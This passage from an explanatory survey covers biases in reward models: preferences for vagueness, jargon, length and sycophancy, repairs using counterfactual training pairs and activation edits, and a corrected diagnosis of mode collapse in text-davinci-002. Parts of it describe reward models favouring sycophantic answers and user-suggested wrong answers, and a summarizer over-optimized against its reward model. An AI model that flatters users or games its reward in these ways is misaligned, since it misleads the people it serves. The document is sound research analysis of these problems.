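No tested repair has followed from this diagnosis. Juzek and Ward suggest recruiting a wider range of raters or rebalancing the preference data, but they leave open whether developers should intervene at all. If the overused words came mainly from supervised fine-tuning examples, neither change would help much. Counting the same words after each stage of Olmo 3's training would be a simple way to find out.

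### Biases traced to preference data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested a repair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five features that reward models might favor too much: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions so that it exaggerated the feature. Rewriting can also change other things, such as polish, so they had the model rewrite the result again without the feature and compared the two rewrites. People then judged the same pairs, with three judgments for each.

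The researchers tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. On average, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time. They chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but this preference wasn't a bias because people usually shared it. Disagreement was lowest for this feature.

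To trace the preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. Raters had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Reward models could have learned from these imbalances and exaggerated them. Their preference for vague answers is harder to explain from the training data. Vagueness had about the same relationship to people's choices there as in the new test, where people liked vague answers much less than the reward models did. The reward models might have inherited this preference from the language models they were built on.

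The researchers fine-tuned reward models on new comparisons. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the response that raters had rejected. These pairs teach a reward model that the feature doesn't make a worse answer better. The researchers also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

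| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The repair made the last two worse because the reward models hadn't favored those features too much in the first place. They had favored sycophantic answers less often than people did, and structured answers about as often. Every new pair puts the feature in the losing response, so a reward model learns to dislike the feature no matter how much it favored it before. Bharadwaj and colleagues had measured these preferences before the repair, so they could have left those two features alone.

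The improvement for jargon and vagueness doesn't prove that the training data caused those preferences, since new examples could also reduce inherited preferences. The researchers didn't train any language models with the repaired reward models, so the effect on chatbots' answers is unknown.

### When a correction for length overshoots

Older reward models often favored long answers, and developers have curated training data to remove this preference. Fein and colleagues tested the resulting models on grade-school math problems. For each problem, they used a wrong answer, a correct answer, and a padded version of the correct answer. The first two were usually under 200 words, and the padded version averaged 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

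The older OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the answers were their normal lengths, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. It was presumably responding to length, so its high score with padding is weak evidence that it could judge the mathematics. Several newer models had the opposite problem, ranking the correct answer above the wrong one less often when the correct answer was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the curated data, although they didn't retrain the models on other data to check.

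They removed the direction for padding from the reward models' activations, as they had done for hedging. The length bias differs between models, and this repair works whether a reward model favors length or penalizes it, whereas a fixed penalty on long answers would make the newer models worse. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both kinds of model. In another test, reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each problem. The repair raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had apparently reduced accuracy very little on that test.

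A developer could also misjudge the direction of the bias by using the wrong test. One of the newer models penalized padding in mathematics, but on a general benchmark its rewards still rose with answer length, with a correlation of 0.27. Longer answers may have deserved higher rewards on that benchmark, because some questions need more explanation. A developer who saw only this correlation might penalize length more and make the overcorrection worse.

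The same method failed for sycophancy. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise get right. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

### A mistaken diagnosis of repetitive answers

Researchers can also blame the wrong stage of training, especially when a developer hasn't published its methods. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an early tuned model, often gave almost the same answer each time it was asked the same question. When asked whether bugs are real, it kept replying that there is no one answer. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it often strongly favored 97, while its base model chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The pseudonymous researcher janus collected these observations in *Mysteries of mode collapse*,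 whose original title ended with "due to RLHF".

At first janus suspected that the model had overfitted to its instruction data, for example by learning a stock reply to controversial questions. But the repetition also appeared in strange kinds of fiction that the data probably didn't cover, so RLHF seemed a better explanation. RLHF was also plausible in theory, because reinforcement learning can encourage unjustified certainty.

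Then several credible sources told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. In a correction at the top of the post, janus writes that over several months, none of the dozens of people who heard about oddities "due to RLHF" objected, and that janus perhaps mistook their silence for confirmation. The observations were still sound, since only the explanation depended on the training method.

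*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* explains that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. This counts as SFT, but raters' preferences can still influence the model through the choice of examples. Suppose half of a model's answers say "there is no one answer", and raters give top marks to 20% of those and 10% of the others. Two thirds of the selected examples will contain the phrase, and a model that imitates them will use it more often. The correction therefore rules out RLHF as the cause in this model, but raters' preferences could still be responsible.

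It doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse in other models either. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes a summarizer that OpenAI had optimized too strongly against a reward model, and that wrote every summary in one peculiar template, with typos. But *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than a model trained with RLHF, and that RLHF models' outputs were sometimes more varied than base models'.

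Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. A prompt that had the model imitate a Python interpreter produced fairly even random numbers, so the model could still vary its output. Developers who relied on the original diagnosis would have looked for a lasting repair in the RLHF reward, but they needed to start with the selection of highly rated examples.
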